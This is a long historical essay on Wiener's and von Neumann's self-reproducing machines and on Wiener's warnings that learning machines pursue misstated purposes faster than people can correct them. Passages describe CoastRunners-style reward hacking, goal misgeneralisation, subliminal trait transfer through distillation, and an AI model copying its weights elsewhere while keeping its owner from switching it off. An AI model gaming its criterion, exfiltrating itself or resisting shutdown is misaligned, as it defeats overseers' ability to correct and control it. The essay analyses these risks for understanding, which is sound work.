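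The automaton uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress in which each description would have to include a description of itself. Von Neumann also denied that the argument was circular. He had defined *A*, *B* and *C*, none of which can reproduce alone, to work for any *X*, and only afterwards chose an *X* that contained them.

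Von Neumann considered a machine shop that would inspect itself and copy what it found. He thought any such copier would have to work out a description first and then build from it, so it is simpler to begin with the description. The parts of a real machine also connect in all directions, which makes it harder to keep track of the ones already listed than it would be in a chain, which has a beginning and an end.

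Von Neumann went on to design a version that runs on a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to its neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, one machine with its description would have needed roughly 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the time could handle, and the first implementation came about forty years later, with some simplifications. Pesavento (1995), who programmed it, notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Christopher Langton had meanwhile shown that a machine can reproduce itself without being a universal constructor, able to build everything else as well. Von Neumann's automaton is therefore also an existence proof, but a much more elaborate one than self-reproduction requires.

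### What each scheme explains

Wiener's apparatus has rough counterparts to von Neumann's components, except for the copier. The motors that set the potentiometers act as the constructor, although they adjust a finished machine instead of assembling one. An engineer acts as the controller by connecting the cables. The list of weights is the description that the apparatus follows. The apparatus does not pass this list on to the next generation, so it has to measure the previous machine again to make another copy.

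When a machine reproduces by having its behaviour copied, damage to the parent can pass to the offspring. If a resistor in one of the white boxes ages and the machine's behaviour changes, the next copy will reproduce the change as far as its own white boxes can. Wiener's machines would therefore inherit acquired characteristics, a kind of inheritance he called "very doubtful" in living things. Von Neumann's automaton generally does not pass on such damage, because the constructor builds from the description and not from the parent's body.

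Von Neumann explained how a machine can pass on the ability to reproduce and how it can produce something more complicated than itself, while Wiener's method does neither. But von Neumann assumed that someone had already written the description, and Wiener showed how to obtain one from a machine whose workings nobody knows, by turning what it does into a list of numbers. Wiener was also closer to real hardware, since von Neumann left fuel and energy out of his first design and admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half the problem, possibly the more important half.

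### Blocks, trains and numbers

Others built working replicators in the 1950s. *From Idea to Reality* describes wooden blocks that the geneticist Lionel Penrose designed with his son Roger in 1957. The blocks came in two shapes, A and B, and could hook together as A-B or as B-A. Loose blocks in a shaken channel collided without linking. If Penrose first put in a linked A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that struck it so that they linked into more A-B pairs, and a B-A pair produced more B-A pairs in the same way.

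Homer Jacobson, a chemist in New York, made an "organism" from two cars on a siding of a model railway. One carried instructions, and the other could detect passing cars and switch the points. The pair selected two suitable cars from the main line and steered them onto the next siding, where those cars formed a second organism. Each car already contained its instructions before it joined, so the parent did not have to pass them on. Jacobson suggested ways to copy the instructions but did not build a version that did so.

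In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of memory locations in the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with small whole numbers. In the simplest version of his rules, which he had first tried by hand on graph paper, a number *n* copied itself into the location *n* places away. If two numbers arrived at the same location, the rules put a different number there, which served as a mutation.

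All these systems depend on something ready-made, but to very different degrees:

| System | What is there already | What the original does |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Shaped blocks, a channel and shaking | Tilts loose blocks so that they hook together |
| Jacobson's trains | Track, sidings and cars with instructions inside | Detects suitable cars and switches the points |
| Barricelli's numbers | A rule that copies numbers | Determines where its copy goes |
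| Von Neumann's automaton | Loose elementary parts | Builds the offspring and copies the description |
| Wiener's transducer | Complete white boxes and the copying apparatus | Responds to noise |

Wiener's transducer does the least, but it passes on more than some of the others. Penrose's pair passes on one choice between two arrangements, and Jacobson's cars already carry their instructions. In Wiener's case, the original determines which of an enormous range of devices a blank set of white boxes becomes. By Penrose's definition, however, the transducer would not have reproduced, because he required the new structure to match the old one in every detail of shape.

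The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in 1962 that reproduction always depends on both a form and its surroundings. One of his examples was a yawn reproducing itself in a room full of people. By this definition Wiener's transducer reproduces, but so do many things from which we learn little about life. Von Neumann had seen the same problem with crystals, which make more of themselves as they grow. He suggested reserving the term for things that can also undergo inheritable mutations. Wiener's copies can vary and pass on their variations, so by that standard he has a better case than the passive role of his black box suggests.

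Engineers of the period also had practical uses in mind. In 1956 Edward Moore proposed that self-reproducing machines could harvest materials from seashores and deserts, and he put the development cost at $50–70 million if all went well. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse imagined a workshop able to make every machine in it, from which whole factories could grow. Both wanted machines that would make useful things as well as more of themselves. Wiener's method could supply working copies of many devices, but someone would still have to manufacture the white boxes.

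### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented his ideas to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that the two processes were entirely different. The fine chemical structure of iron and brass has nothing to do with what a machine part does, whereas living matter is organised down to its molecules. Heredity also has a well-described mechanism, which involves no noise generators or averages. The two complementary strands of DNA separate, and each serves as a template on which a new partner forms.

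Wiener agreed that the details differed, but replied that systems can differ in detail and still help explain each other. He added that rejecting an analogy without proof is as dangerous as asserting one without evidence. He suspected that some of the resistance was emotional, writing that people had more or less got over being compared with apes but found comparison with machines even more insulting.

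Wiener also said that the newer solid-state devices already depended on fine structure in a way that brass wheels did not. He thought that machines and organisms could both turn a structure in space into a message in time and back again. He considered the template account incomplete because it did not explain how the gene and the loose material around it interact. He argued that there had to be some communication between them, and that this communication needed a dynamics.

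Wiener's remark about solid-state devices has held up very well. His idea that structure can turn into a message has also held up, at least in outline, since a cell reads the order of the units along its DNA step by step when it makes a protein. He was also right that a template cannot do anything without forces and motion.

His guesses about what those forces were turned out to be wrong. In 1961 he called the template explanation largely a figure of speech that restated the fact that molecules form in the image of other molecules. This was already known to be wrong, because the bases in DNA pair only adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine, so the order on one strand determines the order on the other. Wiener also described genes as combinations of amino acids and nucleic acids, but genes are made of nucleic acid, and amino acids are the building blocks of proteins.

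Wiener's boldest guess was that molecular frequencies carry heredity. He got the idea partly from power stations. When several generators feed the same lines, one that runs too fast takes on more of the load and slows down, while one that runs too slowly takes on less and speeds up, so their frequencies converge without anyone coordinating them. He thought something similar happened in brain waves, and in 1961 he suggested that a virus might give off infrared oscillations that favour the formation of more of the same virus from the surrounding material. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he still thought it in the spirit of modern physics to suppose that radiation carried the communication between a gene and its surroundings.

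Wiener acknowledged that the matter was undecided. He proposed that experimenters measure which frequencies a mass of virus, such as tobacco mosaic virus, absorbs and emits, and then see whether light of those frequencies affects the production of new virus. But biologists have found no such mechanism, and they can explain the copying without one. Ordinary thermal motion brings the building blocks to the strand, short-range chemical attraction holds the matching ones in place, and enzymes join them.

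These failures weaken Wiener's answer to the biochemists, but they do not affect the copying method, which never relied on the ideas that failed. Wiener had asked for a dynamics to complete the template account, and chemistry of the kind the biochemists were describing provides it.

### Variation without selection

Wiener listed three facts behind Darwin's theory: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from them in ways they can pass on, and some of these differences make survival more likely, though most make it less likely. He argued that his machines allow both variation and inheritance. Copying is never perfectly accurate, so the copies vary, and each copy can serve as the original for another, which preserves the variation and adds more.

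As a rough calculation, suppose each round of copying shifts one of the weights by about 0.09 in a random direction, the error that 10,000 independent readings gave for the weight √2 in the earlier example. Independent errors partly cancel, so after 100 generations the weight will typically have moved by about 0.09 × √100 = 0.9, if the errors stay about the same size. The line has changed a good deal, and every machine in it has inherited the earlier changes. Biologists call this accumulation of undirected changes drift.

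Selection requires that some machines leave more copies than others because of how they differ. Nothing in Wiener's apparatus makes this happen. It copies a badly distorted amplifier as readily as a good one, and an engineer decides which machine to connect next. If he always chooses the best performer, he is selecting as a pigeon breeder does. Copying and choosing then slowly adjust the weights to meet his criterion of merit, which Gabor's machine could do by trial and error without any generations.

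Von Neumann's automaton comes much closer. He considered what would happen if a single element changed at random. A change in the constructor, copier or controller usually prevents the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is in the part of the description that specifies these components, the parent may produce an offspring, but it is likely to be sterile. Either way, the defective line tends to end without anyone having to inspect it. Von Neumann also let the description include an extra machine, *D*, that plays no part in reproduction. A change to the description of *D* produces offspring with a different *D*, which they pass on. If one version of *D* helps a machine gather parts faster than another version does, and each parent keeps a copy of its description, the faster line will make up a growing share of the population. Selection occurs here because the machines that vary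 are also the ones that reproduce.

Even selection may not produce much complexity. Barricelli's numbers could reproduce, mutate and compete, but he complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby, and groups of cooperating numbers appeared that reproduced together. Wiener's machines have a similar limit. Copying errors can move the potentiometers to any position, but they cannot add a white box that the manufacturer left out. Von Neumann's *D* can in principle be any machine that can be built from the available parts, although he gave no reason to expect random changes to produce a useful one.

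Wiener also mentioned that in living things the tendency to vary can itself vary. This can happen only to a small extent in his machines, since the accuracy of a copy depends mainly on the measuring equipment, which the machines do not inherit. Moore advised against giving his artificial plants the ability to evolve, in case they acquired undesirable characteristics.

### Two present-day comparisons

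Distillation, the training of one AI model on another model's outputs, resembles Wiener's method in some respects. The teacher model serves as the black box, and training adjusts the weights of a ready-made network, the student, so that its outputs match the teacher's. But Wiener's noise eventually approximates every possible input, whereas the student is trained only on the teacher's answers to a chosen set of prompts.

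In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire traits with no apparent connection to its training data, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing more than numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

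Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was usually strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Their explanation covers the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of its training procedure.

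An AI model that copied itself to another computer would be more like von Neumann's automaton. A computer can copy the model's weights, a long list of numbers, without interpreting them, much as his automaton copies its chain of girders. The second computer acts as the constructor, but somebody else has already built it. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models for some of the abilities this would require, such as obtaining computing power. A model that succeeded at separate tasks in a controlled test might still fail at the whole process in the real world, where it would also have to keep the computer's owner from switching it off.

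## Why a machine may pursue the wrong purpose and be hard to stop

Wiener's warnings about control do not depend on machines that reproduce. They need only a machine that learns, and in places only one that works quickly. He never set the case out in numbered steps, but his 1960 article and *God and Golem, Inc.* together contain the following argument:

1. A learning machine pursues the criterion of merit that people give it.
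2. People rarely state everything they want.
3. They usually get away with this because they watch what happens and correct it midway. The feedback passes through them.
4. A machine that acts faster than people can follow, or that they cannot inspect until it has finished, takes this correction away.
5. So people must either get the purpose right at the start or keep the power to intervene.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The AI researcher Stuart Russell has often quoted this warning.

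The argument does not assume that the machine is conscious or hostile. It also does not assume that it is more intelligent than people, since Wiener thought that speed and precision already let machines outdo people at many tasks.

### A program that gets better at whatever its task is

Wiener's main evidence about learning machines was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A computer that examined three billion choices a second would need 10²¹ centuries. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, at least three in the opening and never more than twenty, and scored the positions it reached. It usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move.

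The program assumed that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to positions worth 20 or −10, depending on the reply, and another leads to positions worth 7 or 3. The program would play the second move, because its worst result is 3 rather than −10.

The scores were weighted sums of features of the board. Wiener gave two possible sets of weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces: 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2. One move might improve only command, by 2 units, while another improves command by 1, mobility by 1 and pieces by 2. With the first set of weights, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program chooses the second move. With the other set, they score 20 and 17, so it chooses the first. An opponent who has learned to trick the program may find that the trick stops working once the weights change.

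Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In one, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score also came from looking three moves ahead, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. In the other, the program compared its immediate rating of a position with the rating it got by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer together. It practised against a second version of itself, which kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted the new ones if the learning version won. Wiener simplified this a good deal when he described the machine as stopping from time to time to review the games it had won and lost.

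Wiener wrote that Samuel's checkers program needed 10 to 20 hours to surpass its author, but Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. Wiener later added that Samuel was, by his own account, no expert, and that after some instruction and practice he could beat the program again. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported that the program now beat Samuel consistently. In 1967, Samuel still conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program could not outplay checkers masters.

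The program's goal matters more to Wiener's argument than its strength. Samuel decided in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that if he reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. The learning procedure could not have exposed such a mistake, because the program would improve just as steadily with the wrong sign as with the right one.

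Samuel also ran into a milder version of the problem. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position. Once the program had stored all of these positions as wins, every move led to another winning position, and its scores gave it no reason to prefer the move that finished the game. It could keep moving indefinitely without winning. Several early attempts at learning failed because Samuel had not dealt with this properly.

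Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each move needed to reach it. If a win is worth 100 and the score shrinks by 1 per move, a win three moves away is worth 97 and one nine moves away is worth 91, so the program takes the shorter route. When it is losing, the same rule makes it hold out, because a loss nine moves away scores −91 and one three moves away scores −97. Samuel had wanted the program to win reasonably soon but had told it only to win. He could correct this because the failures were harmless and he could run the program again.

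### The condition nobody thinks to mention

Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death, and the sergeant-major, who was the second, will not talk about his own experience. The husband wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills the couple's son at the factory where he works, and the company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knock at the door, realise what must be standing there, and use the third wish to send it away.

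Wiener drew the moral that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and gives people exactly what they request, even if they meant something else. The couple did not say that they wanted the money only if their son stayed alive, and hardly anyone would have thought to say it. People leave out such conditions because everyone they normally deal with takes them for granted.

Folk tales and horror stories are weak evidence about machines, although Wiener treated them as a store of common sense. His better argument starts from the point that a machine can learn a task only if there is a clear test of success. He compared a task without such a test to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that walk away and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and nobody can learn how to win. Anyone who wants a machine to learn war or business has to supply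 the missing test, and will be tempted to choose something easy to count and leave other things out.

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. So the machines would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

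Suppose the rules award one point for each enemy city destroyed and deduct one for each city lost. Destroying ten cities and losing nine would earn 1 point, while not fighting would earn 0. A machine built to maximise points would therefore choose war even when working correctly.

Critics of the time gave more ordinary examples. Burck described an article in which David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler worried that planners might choose a highway's route by calculating physical factors alone and overlook how ugly the road would be. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that a computer works on one problem and ignores everything else, whereas people serve many motives at once even when they think they are concentrating on one. Neisser objected to this narrowness in social, military and government decisions, where people expect a decision-maker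 to do the right thing even in circumstances that nobody anticipated, but not in technical work, where the tests of success are fairly simple.

Unlike Wiener's stories, Neisser's distinction limits the argument. A fuse interrupts an electric current before anyone could notice the fault. Nobody wants a person to approve the interruption first, because the fuse's purpose is narrow and its designer can state almost all of it. Speed becomes dangerous when a machine's instructions are incomplete and the omissions are harmful.

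### What a late correction does

People manage with incomplete instructions because they seldom rely on instructions alone. Wiener described human action as feedback action. A driver, for example, sets off with a rough idea of the route and responds to bends and other cars as they appear, rather than planning every movement of the steering wheel in advance.

Controlling a fast machine requires information as well as the ability to act. Wiener compared the person in charge of such a machine to a patient with tabes dorsalis, who may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand. The person in charge may likewise have a working switch but not know to use it until it is too late.

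Late information can be worse than none. Take again the gun that points 10 degrees off target and moves by 1.2 times the measured error. With up-to-date measurements, its error ran 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08. Now suppose each measurement arrives one step late. If *e*ₙ is the error at step *n*, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − 1.2*e*ₙ₋₁

The gun has been standing still, so the first measurement is out of date but still correct. The gun moves 12 degrees and ends up 2 degrees too far. At the next step, the apparatus is still acting on the old error of 10 degrees, and it pushes the gun another 12 degrees in the same direction. It is now 14 degrees off, worse than when it started. The error runs

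10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1, −25.5, ...

and the swings keep growing. The gun and the rule are the same as before, and every measurement is accurate. Only the delay has changed.

A weaker correction would still work. If the gun moves by only a quarter of the late measurement, the error runs 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and dies away. But the longer the delay, the weaker the correction has to be:

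| Delay in steps | Error dies away if the correction is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

(For a delay of *d* steps, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)).)

People can control a machine that is faster than they are if they correct it gently and can safely wait. Wiener's argument also requires that the machine may do something serious or irreversible while they wait. He included this condition, describing an action "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete.

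Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day more than he can sell, he has about 180,000 unsold bottles after six months. A factory that overproduces ten times as fast leaves him with 1.8 million in the same time. The damage depends on the speed of the machine multiplied by the delay in correcting it, so the same human delay does more damage when machines are faster.

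Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to understand what a machine is doing. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he saw no guarantee that they could do so in less time than the machine takes to finish its task, or even within a given number of generations. Correct criticism of the machine might therefore come too late to be useful.

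Learning makes a machine harder to understand. Wiener distinguished several levels of policy in a game, from the tactics of a single move, through strategy, to deciding how far back past games are still relevant. Each level requires studying more past games than the one below it. To understand a move by a program with fixed weights, a person can look up the weights. If the program learns, they must also find out how the weights reached their present values, which depends on all the games the program has played. Wiener concluded that the designer and the operator lose an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

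The same difficulty arises when people are the faster party. Wiener saw science as a process of control in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of what his work will lead to. He rejected the assumption that using new powers as quickly as possible is always best, but he did not conclude that scientists should stop.

### Switches, failsafe devices and slaves

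In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses half-remembered magic to make a broom fetch water, then cannot recall the words that stop it. The sorcerer comes home just in time to stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it.

Engineers who built nuclear weapons systems placed some hope in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener thought such devices might be necessary but were certainly not enough. He accepted that they work against a danger that somebody has understood. For example, a pump that is going to break down should empty itself rather than burst. But they offer very little protection against a danger that nobody has recognised, because the designer has to know which way of failing is harmless.

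Failsafe devices also would not detect the danger Wiener feared, because they respond to breakdowns. The bottle factory, the war-game machine and Samuel's program with its sign reversed have not broken down, so a sensor would find no fault in them.

Scheduled stops protect somewhat better against unrecognised dangers. The owner of the bottle factory could have it stop every Friday until somebody checks the stock and restarts it. He would not have to foresee what might go wrong, and he could never lose more than a week's production before someone checked. However, he would give up some of the speed he bought the machinery for, and the inspector would still have to recognise a problem. Scheduled stops also work only where stopping is safe. An air-defence system that pauses during an attack may be more dangerous than one that carries on.

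Besides people finding out too late, Wiener had a second reason to think machines would be hard to stop, which he took from slavery. An owner wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. A clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master. Wiener expected that as machines came to operate at higher levels, they would bring us closer to the domination by machines that the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen.

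Wiener's comparison of the machine to a slave is weaker than his argument about delay. A slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and intelligence helps him act on them. Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have such wishes. The comparison works better if the master comes to depend on advice he cannot check. He may then follow even a perfectly loyal slave's judgment, but this is again the problem of inspecting a machine's work in time.

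### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, under Wiener's own title with the words "A Refutation" added. He took Wiener to believe that machines can be original and that they threaten mankind, and he rejected both claims. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he argued, it puts out only what somebody has put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

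Samuel was no more cautious than Wiener about what machines would be able to do. He expected programs that change their own rules, programs that change how they change their rules, and machines that design more capable machines. But he argued that a machine could do none of these things until someone had told it how. However elaborate the process became, he thought, a machine carrying out human wishes would never develop a will of its own. Anyone who denied this had to either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion. He still considered computers useful because their speed and accuracy let them turn data into a form that people could use.

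Samuel allowed for one possible exception, machines built as networks of artificial neurons. Some serious researchers thought that rewards and punishments could train such a network to act purposefully. Nobody would know its internal connections, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. The largest networks anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and Samuel saw no immediate threat. If such machines ever became practical, he wrote, people would have to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

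He told Burck much the same thing four years later. He put the chance of building a reasonable facsimile of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a coronary on the same night. He also stated an assumption left implicit in the refutation, that people could make progress towards such a machine only by understanding thought better, and that their ability to control the machine would grow with their understanding.

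Samuel was still critical of Wiener's 1960 article in March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. In a draft of these comments, Samuel (1981) contrasted that "level-headed" paper with the 1960 article, in which he found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and he objected to blaming the computer for human failings. He approved of Wiener's earlier statement that the dangers of machines were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

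### Which premise Samuel denied

Samuel and Wiener agreed about more than the word "refutation" suggests. Samuel's main point was that a machine pursues what people have told it to pursue, and his remark about give-away checkers illustrates this as well as anything in Wiener. He did not claim that people state everything they want, and when he blamed the harm that computers do on human failings, he was agreeing that the instructions may be wrong. The couple in "The Monkey's Paw" lose their son because the talisman does exactly as they ask, which does not require it to have a will of its own.

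Much of the refutation therefore addresses a claim that Wiener's argument does not use. Wiener is partly to blame, because he opened his article by attacking the view that machines cannot be original, told a story about a genie that wants to kill its rescuer, and compared machines to slaves. A reader could easily conclude that he feared a machine rebellion.

The disagreement is about whether people can keep up with machines. "Nothing comes out that has not been put in" can mean that the output follows from the program and the data, which is true of Samuel's checkers program but does not reassure anyone. It can also mean that the programmer could have foreseen the output. Wiener pointed out that this is false, because a programmer who had foreseen all his program's new habits would have had no difficulty in beating it.

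Samuel came close to granting this. He explained to Burck that the program beat him because it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant to show that the program's win was not mysterious, since a person could in principle do the same analysis. But a person who needs years to check a decision cannot correct it before it takes effect. Samuel was entitled to say that people can in principle understand programs whose rules somebody has written down, but he did not show that they can do so in time.

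Johnson and Kobler had warned that military systems would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck replied that their warnings came from supposition rather than experience, that military experts were already studying the problem, and that a company that handed its judgment over to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. He also thought that computers force people to state their problems more carefully than before, and Samuel's work on the endgame supports this point. The argument from competition is weaker because it assumes that careful firms win. If a mistake takes years to appear, a firm that skips the checking may be ahead until then.

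### Learning systems since then

The exception that Samuel set aside has become the normal case. Most advanced learning systems are now large neural networks, in which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the connections. Somebody still writes the training procedure and chooses the criterion, so Samuel's principle still holds in one sense. But nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and people can build a network without first understanding how it will do its task. Samuel's assumption that control would keep pace with capability depended on people needing that understanding first.

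Experience with such systems also supports the claim that machines pursue the criterion and not the intention behind it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

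The boat is also evidence against a sweeping version of Wiener's conclusion. The program ran far too fast for anyone to supervise its training move by move, and its purpose was wrong from the start, yet no harm came of it. People watched the result in a simulation and could then change the criterion. A trial run lets people correct the machine between attempts rather than during them, and Samuel had relied on the same kind of correction. But a trial reveals only the mistakes that the simulation can represent, as Wiener's war game shows.

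The story of the monkey's paw fits present-day language models less well. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers, and they pick up many conditions that users do not state. A user who asks for a quick way to raise £200 does not usually have to add that his son must not be harmed. Wiener did not anticipate a machine that could learn unstated wishes in this way. The problem remains, however, because the ratings are another criterion of merit, and an answer can please the rater without being right.

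Training a system by a criterion also does not guarantee that it will pursue only that criterion. It may acquire another aim that happened to go with high scores in training. Suppose the finish line in a racing game is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training. A program may learn to head right rather than to finish, and its scores will be the same either way until someone moves the line. In that case, stating the purpose correctly at the start would not be enough, and people would depend more on their power to intervene.

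## How Wiener would divide work between people and machines

People who want to be able to intervene need a role in the work. In part VI of *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked which functions should go to the machine and which to the person. He credited machines with speed and uniformity, since a digital computer could do in a day what would take a whole team a year, with very few blunders. He thought people were better at handling vague ideas not yet properly defined. Poets and painters, for example, work well with material that a computer would have to reject as formless.

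He supported this with an estimate of size. He put a neuron at about a millionth of a cubic millimetre and the smallest transistor of his day at about one cubic millimetre. At one transistor per neuron, a computer equivalent to the brain would fill a sphere about thirty feet across, and in practice at least a fair-sized office building, because nobody could pack the parts so tightly. The argument no longer holds, since chip makers now put more than a hundred million transistors on a square millimetre and language models cope with vague requests every day. Wiener had, however, limited his claim to "the mechanical computers of the present day". He also thought any sensible man would consider human purposes paramount, a reason that would still hold if machines outdid people at everything.

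Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, read Wiener as saying that people and machines have complementary strengths. On their account, machines contribute efficiency, while people contribute creativity and moral responsibility and define the objectives. This is a fair summary, but it mixes two kinds of claim. The claim that people are more creative than machines is about abilities, which may change, but who should set the objectives is a question about whose interests count.

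Wiener's rule was "Render unto man the things which are man's", and unto the computer the things that are the computer's. He meant it to reject both the view of the gadget worshiper, who prefers machines because they neither object nor err as people do, and the view that any mechanical aid to thought is blasphemy. Because the rule does not specify which tasks belong to each, he wanted an independent study of "systems involving both human and mechanical elements", without prejudice for or against machines.

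### Performing, judging and revising

Wiener's examples raise three questions that he did not separate: who performs a task, who judges the result, and who revises the standard of judgement when conditions change. The answers can differ, as when a spelling checker finds doubtful words, the writer judges each suggestion, and dictionary editors decide when a new word counts as correct.

In Wiener's simplest example, one person does all the judging. A man with a wooden leg is already a mixed system of human and mechanical parts, but Wiener belonged to a group working on a more interesting case, an artificial hand. If a man loses a hand at the wrist, most of the muscles that moved his fingers survive in the forearm. When he tries to close the missing hand, these muscles still contract and produce small electrical signals. Electrodes can pick up these signals, and transistor circuits can amplify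 them to control motors in the artificial hand. The wearer learns to use it fairly easily because he sends the same nerve signals as before. Wiener reported that Russian engineers had already made such hands and that some amputees had gone back to work with them.

The wearer of an artificial hand also needs to feel what it touches. Wiener proposed putting pressure gauges in the fingers and connecting them to vibrators on the skin of the stump. A man holding an egg would then feel a stronger vibration as his grip tightened, and could learn to stop before breaking it. The motors do the gripping, but the feedback passes through the wearer, who decides what to pick up, judges the grip, and changes his habits if it keeps failing.

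Wiener then discussed prostheses for parts that people never had. A ship's propeller serves as a dolphin's flukes, and its depth-sounder replaces the dolphin's echolocation. An aircraft has wings like an eagle's, radar for eyes, and an automatic pilot that assists the nervous system. Such machines carry passengers, who have their own purposes but do not control the machines.

### Translation with a critic

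Translation was harder because nobody could state a rule for judging how good a translation was. The United States and Russia each wanted to know what the other was saying, but both were short of translators, and machines had so far produced poor results. Wiener thought a learning machine was the most promising approach. He wrote that a good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gives people who understand its language.

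Since that may be hard to apply, he suggested an easier test. One machine translates a text from English into Danish, and a second, independent machine translates it back. Someone who knows English must be able to recognise the result as equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient.

He did not explain why the test was insufficient, but an example shows the problem. The Danish word *gift* means "poison". Suppose the first machine uses that word to translate "The parcel contains a gift", and the second machine translates it back as "gift". The English sentence comes back unchanged, but a Danish reader would think the parcel contains poison. Two machines that left every text untranslated would also pass. The test does not measure the Danish reader's impression, which was the original criterion.

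A good translation can also fail the test if the second machine makes a mistake when translating it back. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the translation again, but it proves that the first machine made an error only if the second machine is reliable.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to help doctors judge translations they couldn't read. They showed 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, then went through the sentences again with help. For this second round, 35 doctors chosen at random saw each translation turned back into English, which is called back-translation. The other 30 saw a rating from quality-estimation software,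 which scores a translation without a human version for comparison.

Doctors with software ratings made better decisions overall, after weighting for their confidence, but those with back-translations were better at catching the most dangerous errors. Of the nine translations that bilingual doctors considered moderately harmful or worse, the software had rated two as consistent with the original. Wiener had specified independent machines, but Google's system translated in both directions, so errors may have been more likely to cancel out.

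Wiener did not expect linguists to produce a complete set of rules in the foreseeable future. Any translation machine would therefore sometimes err, and even a small chance of error could be dangerous if an important decision depended on the translation. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of discharge instructions in which Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 2 per cent of sentences translated into Spanish and 8 per cent of those translated into Chinese. If such errors occur independently, a five-sentence note translated into Chinese has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34).

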